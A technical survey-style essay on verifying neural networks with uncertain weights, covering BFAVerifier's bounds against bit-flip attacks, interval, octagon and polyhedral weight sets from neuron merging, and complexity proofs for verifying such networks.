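Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, replaces one parameter at a time with an interval that covers every value an attacker could change it to, because testing each change separately would take too long. The largest network in their evaluation has about 6 million weights and biases, so at 8 bits per parameter, an attacker could flip a single bit in about 48 million ways. By default, the tool covers only attacks that alter one parameter, though they may flip several of its bits.

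### How symbolic weights work

BFAVerifier extends DeepPoly, which stores linear lower and upper bounds for each neuron. The extended domain, SymPoly, also allows a weight to be an unknown number in an interval. It handles that weight and the preceding ReLU together to lose less precision.

Suppose a neuron receives a sum s between −1 and 2, and its outgoing weight is between 1 and 3. DeepPoly uses s itself as a lower bound on ReLU(s), and s can be as low as −1. Multiplying this bound by the largest weight gives −3 as a lower bound on the neuron's contribution. But ReLU(s) is never negative, so the smallest weight always gives the smallest contribution. SymPoly therefore multiplies the lower bound by 1, which gives −1, still below the true minimum of 0.

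Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal used this same observation to remove the weights from their MILP. SymPoly applies it before replacing the neuron's value with linear bounds. The rules can handle several uncertain weights in the same way, so they would also be sound for a merged network.

Zhang and colleagues also handle negative inputs correctly. If an input x ranges from a to b and its weight from l to u, they distinguish three cases:

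| Input range | Lower bound on w · x | Upper bound on w · x |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | l · x | u · x |
| b ≤ 0 | u · x | l · x |
| a < 0 < b | line through (a, u · a) and (b, l · b) | line through (a, l · a) and (b, u · b) |

When x and w both range from −1 to 1, these lines give the bounds −1 and 1. The bounds are loose at x = 0, where the product must be 0, but they are sound and need no 0/1 variable. For a quick analysis of a merged network with negative inputs, they would be a good alternative to splitting each input into positive and negative parts.

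BFAVerifier separates the weight's positive values from its negative ones before running SymPoly. In the example with 85, it checks the interval [21, 117] and the single value −43. If SymPoly can't prove the property for an interval, the tool keeps halving that interval. This adds a manageable number of checks when only one weight is uncertain, but in a merged network where hundreds of weights can have either sign, separating all their signs would produce far too many combinations.

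For weights that remain undecided, the tool lists the values that bit flips can produce and uses 0/1 variables to choose among them. Each product is then a 0/1 variable times a neuron's value, which linear constraints can describe exactly if we know bounds on that value. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks. It needs a finite list of values, so it would not directly work for weights that vary continuously.

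Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on ACAS Xu, allowing between one and four flipped bits. SymPoly was up to 30 times as fast as checking every changed network with DeepPoly and proved a similar number of properties. The MILP settled many of the cases that SymPoly could not. Zhang and colleagues ruled out a successful attack for most of the benign networks in their benchmark.

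For ACAS Xu, Zhang and colleagues used networks that other researchers had retrained, because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties on the original ones. Linear bounds can thus be too loose even when all the weights are known exactly. They also expect a greater loss of precision in convolutional networks, where one stored weight is used in many places. Merging makes nearly all the weights uncertain, so the loss would probably be even larger.

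The method is also much less suited to networks with ordinary floating-point weights. Flipping an exponent bit can change 0.078125 to 1.25 · 2¹²⁴, and an interval that includes both numbers would be too wide to be useful in most proofs. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing and attacks are more practical for these networks, since an attacker can almost always compromise them.

### Which sizes and widths are within reach

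The largest networks in these studies are not necessarily the hardest, because some have only one uncertain weight and others only one input. The following cases show how much the problems differ:

| Work | Uncertain weights | Hidden neurons | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | all, by up to δ | 2 layers of 6–20 | one point | exact lowest score |
| Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal | all merged weights | probably 6 layers of 2–32 | region | exact output range of the merged network |
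| Zhang and colleagues | one, often by a large amount | 30–5,120 in total | region | safe bounds, then MILP if needed |
| Meyer | all, random intervals within [−1, 1] | up to 10 layers of 100 | region | safe but very wide bounds |

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's experiment is therefore still the most direct evidence that a solver can exactly handle wide intervals throughout a network. We can't infer from the speed of Jiang and colleagues' checks how a solver would perform on larger merged networks, because those checks have fewer ReLU choices and a fixed input. Zhang and colleagues handle many more neurons, but they don't show that their bounds remain useful when all the weights are uncertain.

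When comparing interval widths, we also have to account for the factor that merging introduces. Suppose all the weights between two layers of 50 neurons lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and we merge each layer into two groups of 25. If each group contains weights close to both ends, the new intervals are about [−12.5, 12.5], because merging multiplies the weights by 25. This factor makes the intervals look very wide next to Jiang and colleagues' δ of 0.091 on one of their credit datasets.

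But each merged source replaces 25 neurons. If all the sources have the value 1, the sum that reaches a target can range from −25 to 25. An unmerged network would give the same range if each of its 50 weights could vary between −0.5 and 0.5. For a fair comparison, we should divide the merged interval by the group size, which gives a δ of 0.5. That is still more than five times 0.091, and it leaves the sign of every weight uncertain.

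Exact solving may be easier than this width suggests, because wide intervals often remove the need for 0/1 variables. The larger problem is that the exact output range may be too wide to prove the property, in which case a faster solver for the same interval network would not help.

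## What would octagon or polyhedral weights add?

Octagon and polyhedral weights would make an abstract network more precise without adding neurons. Intervals allow combinations of weights that merging never needs, and even an exact solver has to account for those combinations when it verifies an interval network. In the three-output example, merging needs only the columns (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) and their weighted averages.

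The original network always satisfies y1 = y2 + y3. If w2 and w3 are the merged weights into y2 and y3, the merged network instead satisfies

y2 + y3 − y1 = (w2 + w3 − 2) · h.

For inputs from −1 to 1, h lies between 0 and 1. With intervals, w2 and w3 range independently over [0, 2], so y2 + y3 − y1 can be anything from −2 to 2. The smallest octagon that contains the two columns includes the constraints w2 + w3 ≤ 2 and w2 + w3 ≥ 2, so w2 + w3 = 2 and y2 + y3 − y1 = 0. This octagon is the line segment between the two columns, so a polyhedron can't do better here.

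Other quantities benefit less or not at all:

| Quantity, for x from −1 to 1 | Original network | Interval network | Octagon network |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 + y3 − y1 | 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| y2 + y3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| y2 − y3 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| y1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| y2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The octagon proves that y2 + y3 stays below 3, which the interval network could not. It doesn't improve the range of y2 − y3, because the extreme pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both come from real columns. The ranges of y1 and y2 stay the same because each of these outputs depends on h and a single weight.

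Some errors remain because each layer has its own constraints. In the original network, y3 is 0 for every positive input. But at x = 1, all three kinds of network allow the weight 1 in the first layer together with the column (2, 0, 2) in the second, which gives y3 = 2. Excluding this combination would require a constraint that connects weights from different layers.

### Comparisons between outputs

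A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so proving that it keeps a label means proving that label's score stays above each of the others. An octagon can limit the difference between two weights, which is what these comparisons need.

Suppose h1 and h2 are never negative and

y1 = 3h1 + 5h2, y2 = 2h1 + 4h2.

Then y1 − y2 = h1 + h2, so y1 is never less than y2. Merging h1 and h2 produces the scaled columns (6, 4) and (10, 8). The intervals [6, 10] and [4, 8] allow the weights 6 and 8 together, so y1 − y2 could be as low as −2h. But the first weight exceeds the second by 2 in both columns. An octagon preserves this difference, so it gives y1 − y2 = 2h, which is never negative.

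Octagons help even when the weights follow no such pattern. If we draw the weights from six sources into two outputs at random between −1 and 1, the average lower bound on the difference between the two merged weights, before scaling, is −1.43 with intervals and −1.04 with octagons.

Intervals can match this precision in the last layer, though. Since output neurons apply no ReLU, we can add an output d = y1 − y2 to the original network before merging it. The weights into d are 3 − 2 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1, and merging turns them into exactly 2. In the three-output example, an extra output for y2 + y3 − y1 would have weight 0 from both hidden neurons, so the interval network would also prove that this output is always 0. For a classifier with ten classes, nine extra outputs are enough to compare one label with all the others.

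I think octagons would therefore be useful mainly in the hidden layers. Suppose two hidden neurons compute g1 = ReLU(3h1 + 5h2) and g2 = ReLU(2h1 + 4h2), and a later output is y = g1 − g2. If we merge h1 and h2 but keep g1 and g2 separate, intervals again allow −2h and the octagon again gives 2h. An extra output can't compute this difference directly from h1 and h2, because ReLU is applied before the subtraction.

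### Weights that share a target

Octagons can also tighten the range of a single output if an earlier layer has merged targets. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, with

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = h1 + h2.

The largest value of y in the original network is 2. Merging h1 and h2 gives a neuron whose two incoming weights each range over [0, 1], followed by an edge of weight 2. If both incoming weights are 1, the output can reach 4. But the original rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each add up to 1, so an octagon can require the merged neuron's weights to do the same. The merged neuron is then a weighted average of x1 and x2, and the output can't exceed 2.

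The same kind of constraint recovers the precision lost by shifting negative inputs. If t = x + 1 and an octagon constrains the merged neuron's weight w and its bias to add up to 0, the sum becomes w · (t − 1), which never exceeds 1. With intervals, the sum could reach 3.

In a merged matrix, two weights can restrict each other only if they share a source or a target. All weights in a column depend on the same choice of column from the source group, and all weights in a row depend on the same choice of row from the target group. Two weights that share neither depend on separate choices, so every combination of their extreme values can occur.

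Weights into the same unmerged target are also unrelated, because they come from different source groups and there is only one row to choose. All targets in the last layer are unmerged, so an octagon there can't tighten the range of one output for given values of the neurons that feed it, though it can relate two outputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also define an octagon network directly, without merging anything. One input feeds two hidden neurons through weights a and b, which feed one output through weights c and d. The constraints are

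−1 ≤ a − b ≤ 1, −2 ≤ a + b ≤ 2

−3 ≤ c − d ≤ 2, −5 ≤ c + d ≤ 4

At input 1, the output can reach 5.5, with a = 0.5, b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and d = 3.5. If we replace each octagon with the smallest box around it, the maximum rises to 9.75. c and d restrict each other even though their shared target is unmerged, because their octagon didn't come from merging.

### When polyhedra are more precise than octagons

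Octagons can only relate two weights at a time, through their sum or difference. Suppose three non-negative hidden neurons each feed a separate output with weight 1. After we merge the neurons, the scaled columns are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and each column sums to 3.

Intervals allow the weights to have any sum from 0 to 9. The octagon requires every pair of weights to add up to at most 3, but it still allows (0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), whose sums are 0 and 4.5. A polyhedron can include the constraint w1 + w2 + w3 = 3, which makes the outputs always add up to exactly 3h.

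Polyhedra have no advantage over octagons for comparing two outputs, because the octagon already contains the exact smallest and largest difference between the two weights from each source. Polyhedra become useful when a property or a later neuron combines three or more values, or gives two values coefficients of different magnitudes.

### From infinitely many matrices to finitely many

A weight set must contain every matrix that the soundness proof could use. There are infinitely many such matrices, because the proof mixes columns and rows in proportions that can vary continuously.

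For convex weight sets, we only need the unmixed choices, in which every share is 0 or 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these binary mergings. Their matrix with rows (1, −2, 3), (4, −5, 6) and (7, −8, 9), merged as before, has four of them.

Suppose we mix the first two columns in the proportions ¾ and ¼, and the first and third rows equally. After scaling, both rows of the merged matrix are (3.5, 6). We get the same matrix by mixing the four binary mergings, with each one's share equal to its column share times its row share:

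| Source and target | Share | Top-left weight | Bottom-left weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source, first target | ¾ · ½ = ⅜ | 2 | 8 |
| Second source, first target | ¼ · ½ = ⅛ | −4 | −10 |
| First source, third target | ¾ · ½ = ⅜ | 14 | 8 |
| Second source, third target | ¼ · ½ = ⅛ | −16 | −10 |
| Weighted average | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The proof uses the same multiplication for any number of groups. If the column choices have shares α1, α2, … and the row choices have shares β1, β2, …, the matrix that combines column choice j with row choice k gets the share αjβk. These products are non-negative, and they add up to 1 because both lists of shares do. Every merged matrix is therefore a weighted average of binary mergings, so any convex set that contains the binary mergings also contains every merged matrix.

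The reverse doesn't hold, so even the smallest convex set usually contains matrices that merging can't produce. Averaging the first and last binary mergings in the table gives −7 in the top left and −1 in the bottom left. We have to mix the columns equally to get −1 in the bottom left. The top-left weight is then also −1, whatever rows we use, so merging can't produce this average.

### Sets that are not convex

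If we store only a finite list of matrices, the binary mergings are no longer enough. In the three-output example, the first layer's list would be 1 and −1, which we saw can't produce the correct y1 at x = 1.

A finite list can still work if it contains the right averages. Here we can replace the first layer's weights with 0.5 and −0.5, which reproduce the original outputs for positive and negative inputs. The resulting network is more precise than any of the convex ones, because y1 can't exceed 1 on inputs from −1 to 1.

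Sotoudeh and Thakur explain that such a list exists only because ReLU has two linear pieces, and that the list grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent generally require infinitely many matrices. Convex sets are less precise, but they let us cover the infinitely many averages without listing them.

### How a computer stores an octagon

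Octagons and polyhedra come from program analysis, where they describe the values of a program's variables. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* introduces octagons as a compromise between intervals and polyhedra. One of its examples is a program that simulates a random walk of m steps and counts the final positions in an array that runs from −m to m. To prove that the program never writes outside the array, an analyser must show that the position a satisfies a − m ≤ 0 and −a − m ≤ 0. Octagons can express these constraints when m is unknown, but intervals can't.

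Miné stores an octagon as a table of bounds on differences. Each variable v is represented by two, v⁺ for v and v⁻ for −v. A sum such as v1 + v2 ≤ 3 becomes the difference v1⁺ − v2⁻ ≤ 3, and a single bound such as v1 ≤ 1 becomes v1⁺ − v1⁻ ≤ 2. For N variables, the table has 2N rows and 2N columns. Most constraints appear twice, so storing a triangular table saves about half the memory. *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) presents its algorithms for the full square table to keep them simple.

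The same octagon can have several tables, because some constraints follow from others. For example, v1 − v2 ≤ 1 and v2 − v3 ≤ 2 imply v1 − v3 ≤ 3. Miné treats the table as a graph in which every constraint is an edge, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the implied limits. A further step combines bounds on single variables, so that v1 ≤ 1 and v2 ≤ 2 give v1 + v2 ≤ 3. The procedure, which he calls strong closure, takes time proportional to N³. It makes every limit as tight as possible, and two non-empty octagons over the real numbers are equal exactly when their closed tables are.

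Miné finds the smallest octagon around two others by closing both tables and taking the larger limit at each position. Merged weights don't need the closing step, because a single matrix is a point, so its table contains exact sums and differences and is already closed. Taking the largest limit at each position over all binary mergings therefore gives the smallest octagon, and its table is closed too.

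### What building an octagon costs

A layer with 48 source neurons and 48 target neurons is slightly smaller than one between two hidden layers of ACAS Xu. If we merge each side into 8 groups of 6, the merged matrix has 64 weights. Each of the 16 groups offers six choices, so there are 6¹⁶ binary mergings, about 2.8 trillion. A computer that processed a million per second would need more than a month.

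We don't have to list them to build the octagon. It has two bounds for each of the 64 weights and four constraints for each of the 2,016 pairs:

2 · 64 + 4 · 2,016 = 8,192 constraints.

Two weights involve at most two source groups and two target groups, so we can find their four limits from at most 6⁴ = 1,296 choices. The full table is 128 by 128 and takes up about 131 kilobytes at 8 bytes per number.

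Most of these constraints are also redundant, because only 448 of the 2,016 pairs share a source or a target, and the intervals already imply the constraints on the rest. The two weights in each of the 448 pairs have one group in common, so there are at most 6³ = 216 choices per pair. This leaves fewer than 100,000 cases to check, plus the single bounds, and at most 1,920 constraints to store.

### What building a polyhedron costs

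*Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) introduced polyhedra into program analysis, before octagons. A polyhedron can use any linear inequality, so the number of weights doesn't limit the number of constraints. Even with two weights, the smallest polyhedron around a set of points is a polygon that can have any number of sides.

According to Miné, the memory needed for polyhedron analysis grows exponentially in practice with the number of variables, while octagons need quadratic memory and intervals need linear memory. One reason for the exponential growth is that many programs store a polyhedron's corners as well as its inequalities. A 64-dimensional box needs only 128 inequalities but has 2⁶⁴ corners, or about 18 billion billion.

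The polyhedron is easier to describe if the targets are unmerged, as in the last layer, because we can then pick a column for each source group independently of the other groups. With 48 sources in 8 groups, we can store the 48 scaled columns and allow any weighted average within each group. This describes the smallest polyhedron exactly without listing all 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) combinations of columns.

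For hidden layers, we could choose a few useful inequalities and compute only their limits. The resulting polyhedron may not be the smallest, but it is still sound. Computing the limit of an inequality that involves all eight weights in one column takes little work, because once we fix the source, we can pick the best target in each group separately. With six sources and 48 targets, this takes 288 products of a coefficient and a weight.

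For an inequality that involves all 64 weights, we can try the 1.7 million combinations of sources and again pick the best targets separately. This is more work, but much less than trying 2.8 trillion matrices. So we could add a moderate number of such inequalities to an octagon if we knew which ones would help prove the property.

### Software and missing experiments

Programs for handling octagons and polyhedra already exist. Miné has released *The Octagon Abstract Domain Library* as free software, and Sotoudeh and Thakur cite the APRON library and the Parma Polyhedra Library as other tools for numerical abstract domains. Sotoudeh and Thakur also released code for building abstract networks, but they don't say in their paper which weight sets it supports. The paper contains no experiments, and they leave the effect on verification times to future work. They expect their approach to make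 verification more scalable because Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal reported an improvement with intervals.

Nobody seems to have published a network with octagon or polyhedral weights at the scale of ACAS Xu. Researchers have used similar shapes for neuron values rather than weights. For example, *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) studies sets that trade precision against speed when a verifier tracks the values inside an ordinary network.

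We therefore don't know how much precision octagon weights would gain on a trained network. We could start with the random groupings from the ACAS Xu experiment and, for each pair of weights with a common source or target, compare the octagon's limits with those implied by the intervals. This requires no verifier and only the small amount of computation described above. Measuring the gain in the output range is harder, because the verifier must handle products of neuron values and weights that depend on each other.

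## Why do the interval methods fail on octagon and polyhedral weights?

The interval methods work because the worst weights are the same for all non-negative neuron values. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal could therefore write them into their program as constants. Octagon and polyhedral weights can restrict each other, so raising one may force another down. Which of them should be high then depends on the neuron values they multiply.

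The octagon network that Sotoudeh and Thakur define directly shows this. Its output is y = c · h1 + d · h2, where c − d lies between −3 and 2 and c + d between −5 and 4. The allowed weights form a rectangle with corners (3, 1), (0.5, 3.5), (−1.5, −3.5) and (−4, −1). A linear function is always largest at a corner, and for non-negative h1 and h2 it must be one of the first two:

| Hidden values | Best weights in the octagon | Largest output | Largest output with the surrounding intervals |
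|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 9.5 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) or (0.5, 3.5) | 4 | 6.5 |
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 3.5) | 7.5 | 10 |

With intervals, the best weights are (3, 3.5) in every row. With the octagon, the upper limit U is the larger of 3h1 + h2 and 0.5h1 + 3.5h2, so y ≤ U means that y must satisfy at least one of two linear constraints, one for each corner. Two corners are manageable, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

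We could instead keep c and d as variables, but then c · h1 and d · h2 are products of two unknowns, and the constraints become bilinear. Fixing either factor makes them linear again, so at a fixed input, a single layer without an activation function is still a linear program. For example, at h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, we maximise 2c + d under the four inequalities. Over a whole input region, both factors vary, so the constraints stay bilinear.

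### A single layer can be NP-hard

Verifying octagon networks is NP-hard because they include ordinary networks. In ordinary networks the difficulty comes from ReLU, but an octagon layer is hard to verify even without ReLU, as the following proof shows. We derived the proof from the standard definitions, and it comes from neither of the papers on abstract networks.

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding the size of the largest one is a classic NP-hard problem. Given a graph with k vertices, we build a layer with one input xi and one weight wi for each vertex i:

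0 ≤ xi ≤ 1, −1 ≤ wi ≤ 1

wi + wj ≤ 0 for every edge between i and j

y = w1x1 + … + wkxk

The largest possible y is the size of the largest independent set.

We can make y this large by giving the vertices of a largest independent set the weight 1 and the input 1, and all other vertices the weight −1 and the input 0. No edge joins two vertices of weight 1, so every constraint holds, and y equals the number of vertices in the set.

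No allowed weights can make y larger. An input between 0 and 1 contributes at most wi if wi is positive, and at most 0 otherwise. Two vertices joined by an edge can't both have positive weights, since their weights add up to at most 0, so the vertices with positive weights form an independent set. Each of these vertices contributes at most 1, so y is at most the size of that set.

With independent intervals, the same layer takes no work to solve. We set all weights and inputs to 1 and get k.

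In a triangle, every two vertices share an edge, so the largest independent set has one vertex and the true maximum of y is 1. Ignoring the relations between the weights gives 3. The output reaches 1 at the input (1, 0, 0) with the weights (1, −1, −1), and at (0, 1, 0) with the weights (−1, 1, −1). Halfway between these inputs, at (½, ½, 0), the largest output is 0 because w1 + w2 can't be positive. It is also 0 at (1, 1, 1), which would be the best input if the weights were intervals. A solver that improves a solution in small steps could therefore get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one exists.

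Approximating the maximum is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to estimate the size of the largest independent set within a factor of k^0.99. Ignoring the relations already gives an answer within a factor of k, so no fast method can guarantee much better on every octagon. Particular octagons may still be much easier.

The problem is easier when no weight can be negative. Suppose the three weights in the triangle range over [0, 1] and each pair adds up to at most 1. Raising an input never lowers the output, so the input (1, 1, 1) maximizes the output for all allowed weights. A single linear program over the weights then gives the maximum, which is 1.5. The problem is hard only when the best input depends on the weights and the best weights depend on the input.

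### The same problem in robust optimization

This kind of problem is called disjoint bilinear programming. The goal is to maximize xᵀMy, where M is a fixed matrix and separate linear inequalities restrict x and y. The layer above has this form, with the inputs as one vector and the weights as the other. *LP-based Approximations for Disjoint Bilinear and Two-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization* (El Housni, Foussoul and Goyal, 2021) cites an earlier proof that the general problem is NP-hard and adds results on how well we can approximate it.

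One of these results is that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any finite factor, the smallest value of x · y when both vectors are non-negative and certain sums of their entries must be large enough. The proof starts from a puzzle in which we must label variables true or false so that each of several groups of three contains both labels. We give x and y one entry per variable and require each vector's entries in each group to add up to at least 1. Then x · y is 0 only if no variable has a positive entry in both vectors. In that case, labelling variables true where x is positive and false elsewhere solves the puzzle. Conversely, any solution of the puzzle gives vectors whose product is 0.

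If we read x as inputs and y as weights, this is a polyhedral layer with no negative numbers, and the question is whether its output can be 0. Non-negative weights made the upper bound easy in the triangle, but they don't make lower bounds easy when constraints also link the inputs to each other.

The news is better for maximising x · y when both vectors are non-negative and the constraints only limit how large weighted sums can be. For this case, El Housni and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose error factor grows more slowly than the product of two logarithms, one for the number of constraints on each vector. The independent-set layer almost fits. If we write wi = ui − 1, the new weights range over [0, 2], each edge requires ui + uj ≤ 2, and the output becomes

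y = (u1x1 + … + ukxk) − (x1 + … + xk).

The subtracted sum breaks the guarantee, because an answer close to the first sum may be far from the difference. El Housni and colleagues face the same problem in two-stage robust optimization, where a planner makes some decisions in advance, an adversary picks the worst demand, and the planner then covers the unmet demand at the lowest cost. The cost of the worst demand is a product of demands and prices minus a linear term for what the planner has already covered. They find this difference hard to approximate directly, so they approximate the whole planning problem.

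### Weight sets produced by merging

The independent-set proof uses an arbitrary octagon whose weights all lead into one unmerged output. Merging never creates relations between such weights, so it could not produce this octagon. The octagons that merging does produce have more structure, so their complexity needs a separate argument.

Merged hidden neurons are enough to make the problem hard. A graph with k ≥ 3 vertices corresponds to an ordinary network with k inputs between 0 and 1, one for each vertex. The network has one hidden neuron for each vertex and one for each pair of vertices not joined by an edge. Each hidden neuron has weight 1 on the inputs for its vertex or pair and −1 on all other inputs. The output is the average of the hidden neurons.

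Now merge all n hidden neurons into one neuron h. The weights into the output were all 1/n, so the merged weight is 1 and y = h. The incoming weights get the smallest octagon around the original rows:

- Each weight is 1 in some rows and −1 in others, so it ranges over [−1, 1].
- If an edge joins i and j, no row has a 1 in both places, so wi + wj is at most 0.
- If no edge joins them, their own row has a 1 in both places, so wi + wj can reach 2 and the octagon adds no upper limit.

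The remaining sums and differences reach the extremes that the intervals allow. The result is exactly the octagon from the proof, and ReLU doesn't change the maximum because the maximum is positive. The original network has at most k(k + 1)/2 hidden neurons, so we can build it in polynomial time. Finding the output range of an octagon network is therefore NP-hard even if the octagon comes from merging and the only ReLU neuron is the merged one.

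In this example, the smallest polyhedron is both more precise than the octagon and easier to analyse. Its corners are the original rows, so we can find the largest h by trying each row. No row has more than two positive weights, so h never exceeds 2, whereas over the octagon it can reach the size of the largest independent set. This approach takes a lot of computation when a layer has many merged sources and targets, because the number of binary mergings grows exponentially.

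Relations between weights that share a source are easier to handle than relations between weights that share a target. Weights that share a source all multiply the same non-negative value, so the column that maximises a single linear combination of outputs doesn't depend on that value. In the merged three-output example, the column (2, 2, 0) maximises y2 − y3 for every value of h. Weights that share a target multiply different neurons, so the maximising weights depend on the values of those neurons.

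### Target neurons are no longer independent

The interval encoding can treat each target neuron separately because, at a given input, the possible outputs of a layer form a box. With octagon weights, the possible outputs at a single input may not form a box. In the three-output example with h = 1, the intervals allow every pair (y2, y3) in the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], but the octagon allows only the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Computing the exact range of each output with linear programs and then treating the ranges as independent would give the whole square again.

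These relations can make a problem hard that is easy for intervals. With a fixed input and one hidden layer, we could calculate each interval neuron's range and finish with a linear program. Now let the constant input 1 feed k pairs of hidden neurons through the weights ti and −ti, where ti lies between −1 and 1. An octagon can keep the two weights opposite by requiring their sum to be 0. The network computes

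pi = ReLU(ti), ni = ReLU(−ti)

y1 = (p1 + n1) + … + (pk + nk)

y2 = c1(p1 − n1) + … + ck(pk − nk)

The output y1 reaches k only if every ti is 1 or −1. So the network can return y1 = k and y2 = 0 exactly when the partition problem for the numbers c1, …, ck has a solution. The interval version needed one more hidden layer. If the weights in each pair were independent, pi and ni could both be ½, and the network could return these outputs for every list of numbers.

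### Curved sets of inputs

We can also ask which inputs can produce a given output, a question already studied for linear equations with uncertain coefficients. *The Shape of the Solution Set for Systems of Interval Linear Equations* (Alefeld, Kreinovich and Mayer, 1998) considers all vectors x that satisfy Ax = b for some allowed A and b. This set has flat sides if every coefficient ranges over its own interval, but it can be curved if further conditions relate the coefficients to one another.

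A small layer with octagon weights shows how a curve arises. It has the inputs x1 and x2 and a third input fixed at 1:

y1 = w · x1, y2 = x2 − w · 1

The matrix contains the entries w and −w, where w ranges over [½, 2], and an octagon can express the relation between them. The output (1, 0) requires w · x1 = 1 and w = x2, so only inputs with x1 · x2 = 1 can produce it. These inputs form part of a hyperbola. If the weights were independent, the inputs would fill the square [½, 2] × [½, 2].

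A mixed integer linear program can't describe this hyperbola exactly. Once we fix its 0/1 variables, the remaining constraints describe a set with flat sides, and finitely many such sets can't form a curve. So no choice of constants or extra 0/1 variables can extend the exact interval encoding to every octagon layer.

In *Tolerable Solution Set*, Sharaya and Shary study the inputs for which every allowed matrix gives an output within fixed bounds, where the matrices can satisfy polyhedral constraints. These are the safe inputs of one layer with polyhedral weights, and they form a set with flat sides because each corner of the weight set contributes linear inequalities. In the triangle, y ≤ ½ holds for all allowed weights exactly when x1 − x2 − x3 ≤ ½ and the two similar inequalities hold. But the weight set may have exponentially many corners, and a verifier must show that the whole input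 region satisfies all their inequalities.

### Does the problem stay in NP?

Verifying an interval network is in NP because a list of 0/1 values is enough to confirm a violation. A single octagon layer with one output also has short evidence of a violation if its weights and inputs are bounded. For any fixed weights, the output is largest at some corner of the input region. With the input fixed at that corner, the output is largest at some corner of the weight set. The maximum therefore occurs at a pair of corners, which we can write down with a reasonable number of digits.

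With two outputs, listing the inputs and weights can fail as evidence. For example, suppose the inputs to the hyperbola layer must satisfy x1 = 2x2. The layer then outputs (1, 0) only when x1 = √2 and x2 = w = 1/√2, and we can't write these numbers as fractions. Some other kind of evidence might still exist.

A result about neural network training largely settles the question (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*). The class ∃ℝ contains the problems we can translate in polynomial time into asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. It contains NP, and researchers widely expect it to be larger. The paper starts from a known ∃ℝ-complete problem whose equations are all x + y = z or x · y = 1. If such a system has a solution, it has one with every variable between ½ and 2.

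An octagon layer can represent these systems. Each variable becomes an input, each sum becomes a linear condition on the inputs, and each product becomes a copy of the hyperbola layer with its own weight w. If we place the copies side by side in one layer, that layer can produce the required outputs exactly when the system has a solution. Verifying an arbitrary octagon network is therefore ∃ℝ-hard, even with one layer and no activation function.

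The verification problem for ReLU networks is in ∃ℝ, because we can write z = ReLU(s) as z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. Verification is therefore ∃ℝ-complete for octagon and polyhedral networks of any depth, so it isn't in NP unless NP = ∃ℝ.

This holds even for a single fixed input and a single output, with two hidden layers. Interval weights in the first layer set the variables. The second layer computes how far each equation is off in either direction, and the output is minus the sum of these errors. The output's maximum is 0 exactly when the system has a solution.

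Training gives a second argument for the same conclusion. Exact training is the problem of deciding whether one choice of weights can send several inputs to their correct outputs. We can encode this as whether a network with a separate copy for each data point can produce all the correct outputs at once, using octagon constraints to make corresponding weights equal. Independent intervals couldn't encode training this way, because each copy could use different weights. Abrahamsen and colleagues prove that training is ∃ℝ-complete with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends this to fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

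These results concern exact answers. Abrahamsen and colleagues say they don't know whether training remains as hard if small errors are allowed. A verifier that tolerates small errors may also avoid irrational solutions, since a slightly larger unsafe set would contain outputs that rational values can produce. The independent-set problem would remain NP-hard, because its answer is a whole number and can be recovered by rounding any estimate with an error below ½.

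The ∃ℝ proof also doesn't cover networks produced by merging, because its hyperbola layer relates two weights that share neither a source nor a target, and merging never relates such weights. Finding the output range of a merged octagon network is NP-hard, but it is not known whether the corresponding decision problem is in NP.

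## Which methods could verify octagon and polyhedral networks?

A brief literature search found no published verifier for octagon or polyhedral networks, though a wider search might. Unless P = NP, the hardness results rule out a method that is both fast and exact on every such network. They do not rule out fast methods that use the way merging relates the weights, or that compute looser bounds. Most of the components for such methods already exist in optimization and in verifiers for ordinary networks.

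### When constraints only relate weights with the same source

The products of weights and neuron values are harmless if every constraint stays within one column. Let a source neuron have the non-negative value x, let w be the column of weights on its outgoing edges, and let the inequalities Aw ≤ b describe the allowed columns, where A and b contain fixed numbers. We introduce a vector z for the contributions wx and multiply the inequalities by x:

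Az ≤ bx

Both z and x are variables, but nothing multiplies them together, so the constraints are linear.

The constraints Az ≤ bx are also exact if the set of allowed columns is bounded. When x is positive, dividing z by x gives a column w that satisfies Aw ≤ b. When x is 0, the constraints become Az ≤ 0, and only z = 0 satisfies them, because any other solution would be a direction in which the weights could grow without limit while staying in the set.

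In the merged three-output example, the octagon requires w1 = 2 and w2 + w3 = 2. Multiplying by h gives z1 = 2h and z2 + z3 = 2h. Each output yi equals zi, so the solver can prove y1 = y2 + y3.

The idea is much older than neural network verification. In Dantzig and Wolfe's generalized linear programming, the solver chooses columns of coefficients from convex sets and also chooses the amounts that multiply them. Soyster (1973) studied linear programs with column-wise uncertainty, where the constraints must hold for every choice of columns from given convex sets. Here we apply the idea to abstract networks, and nobody seems to have tested that application.

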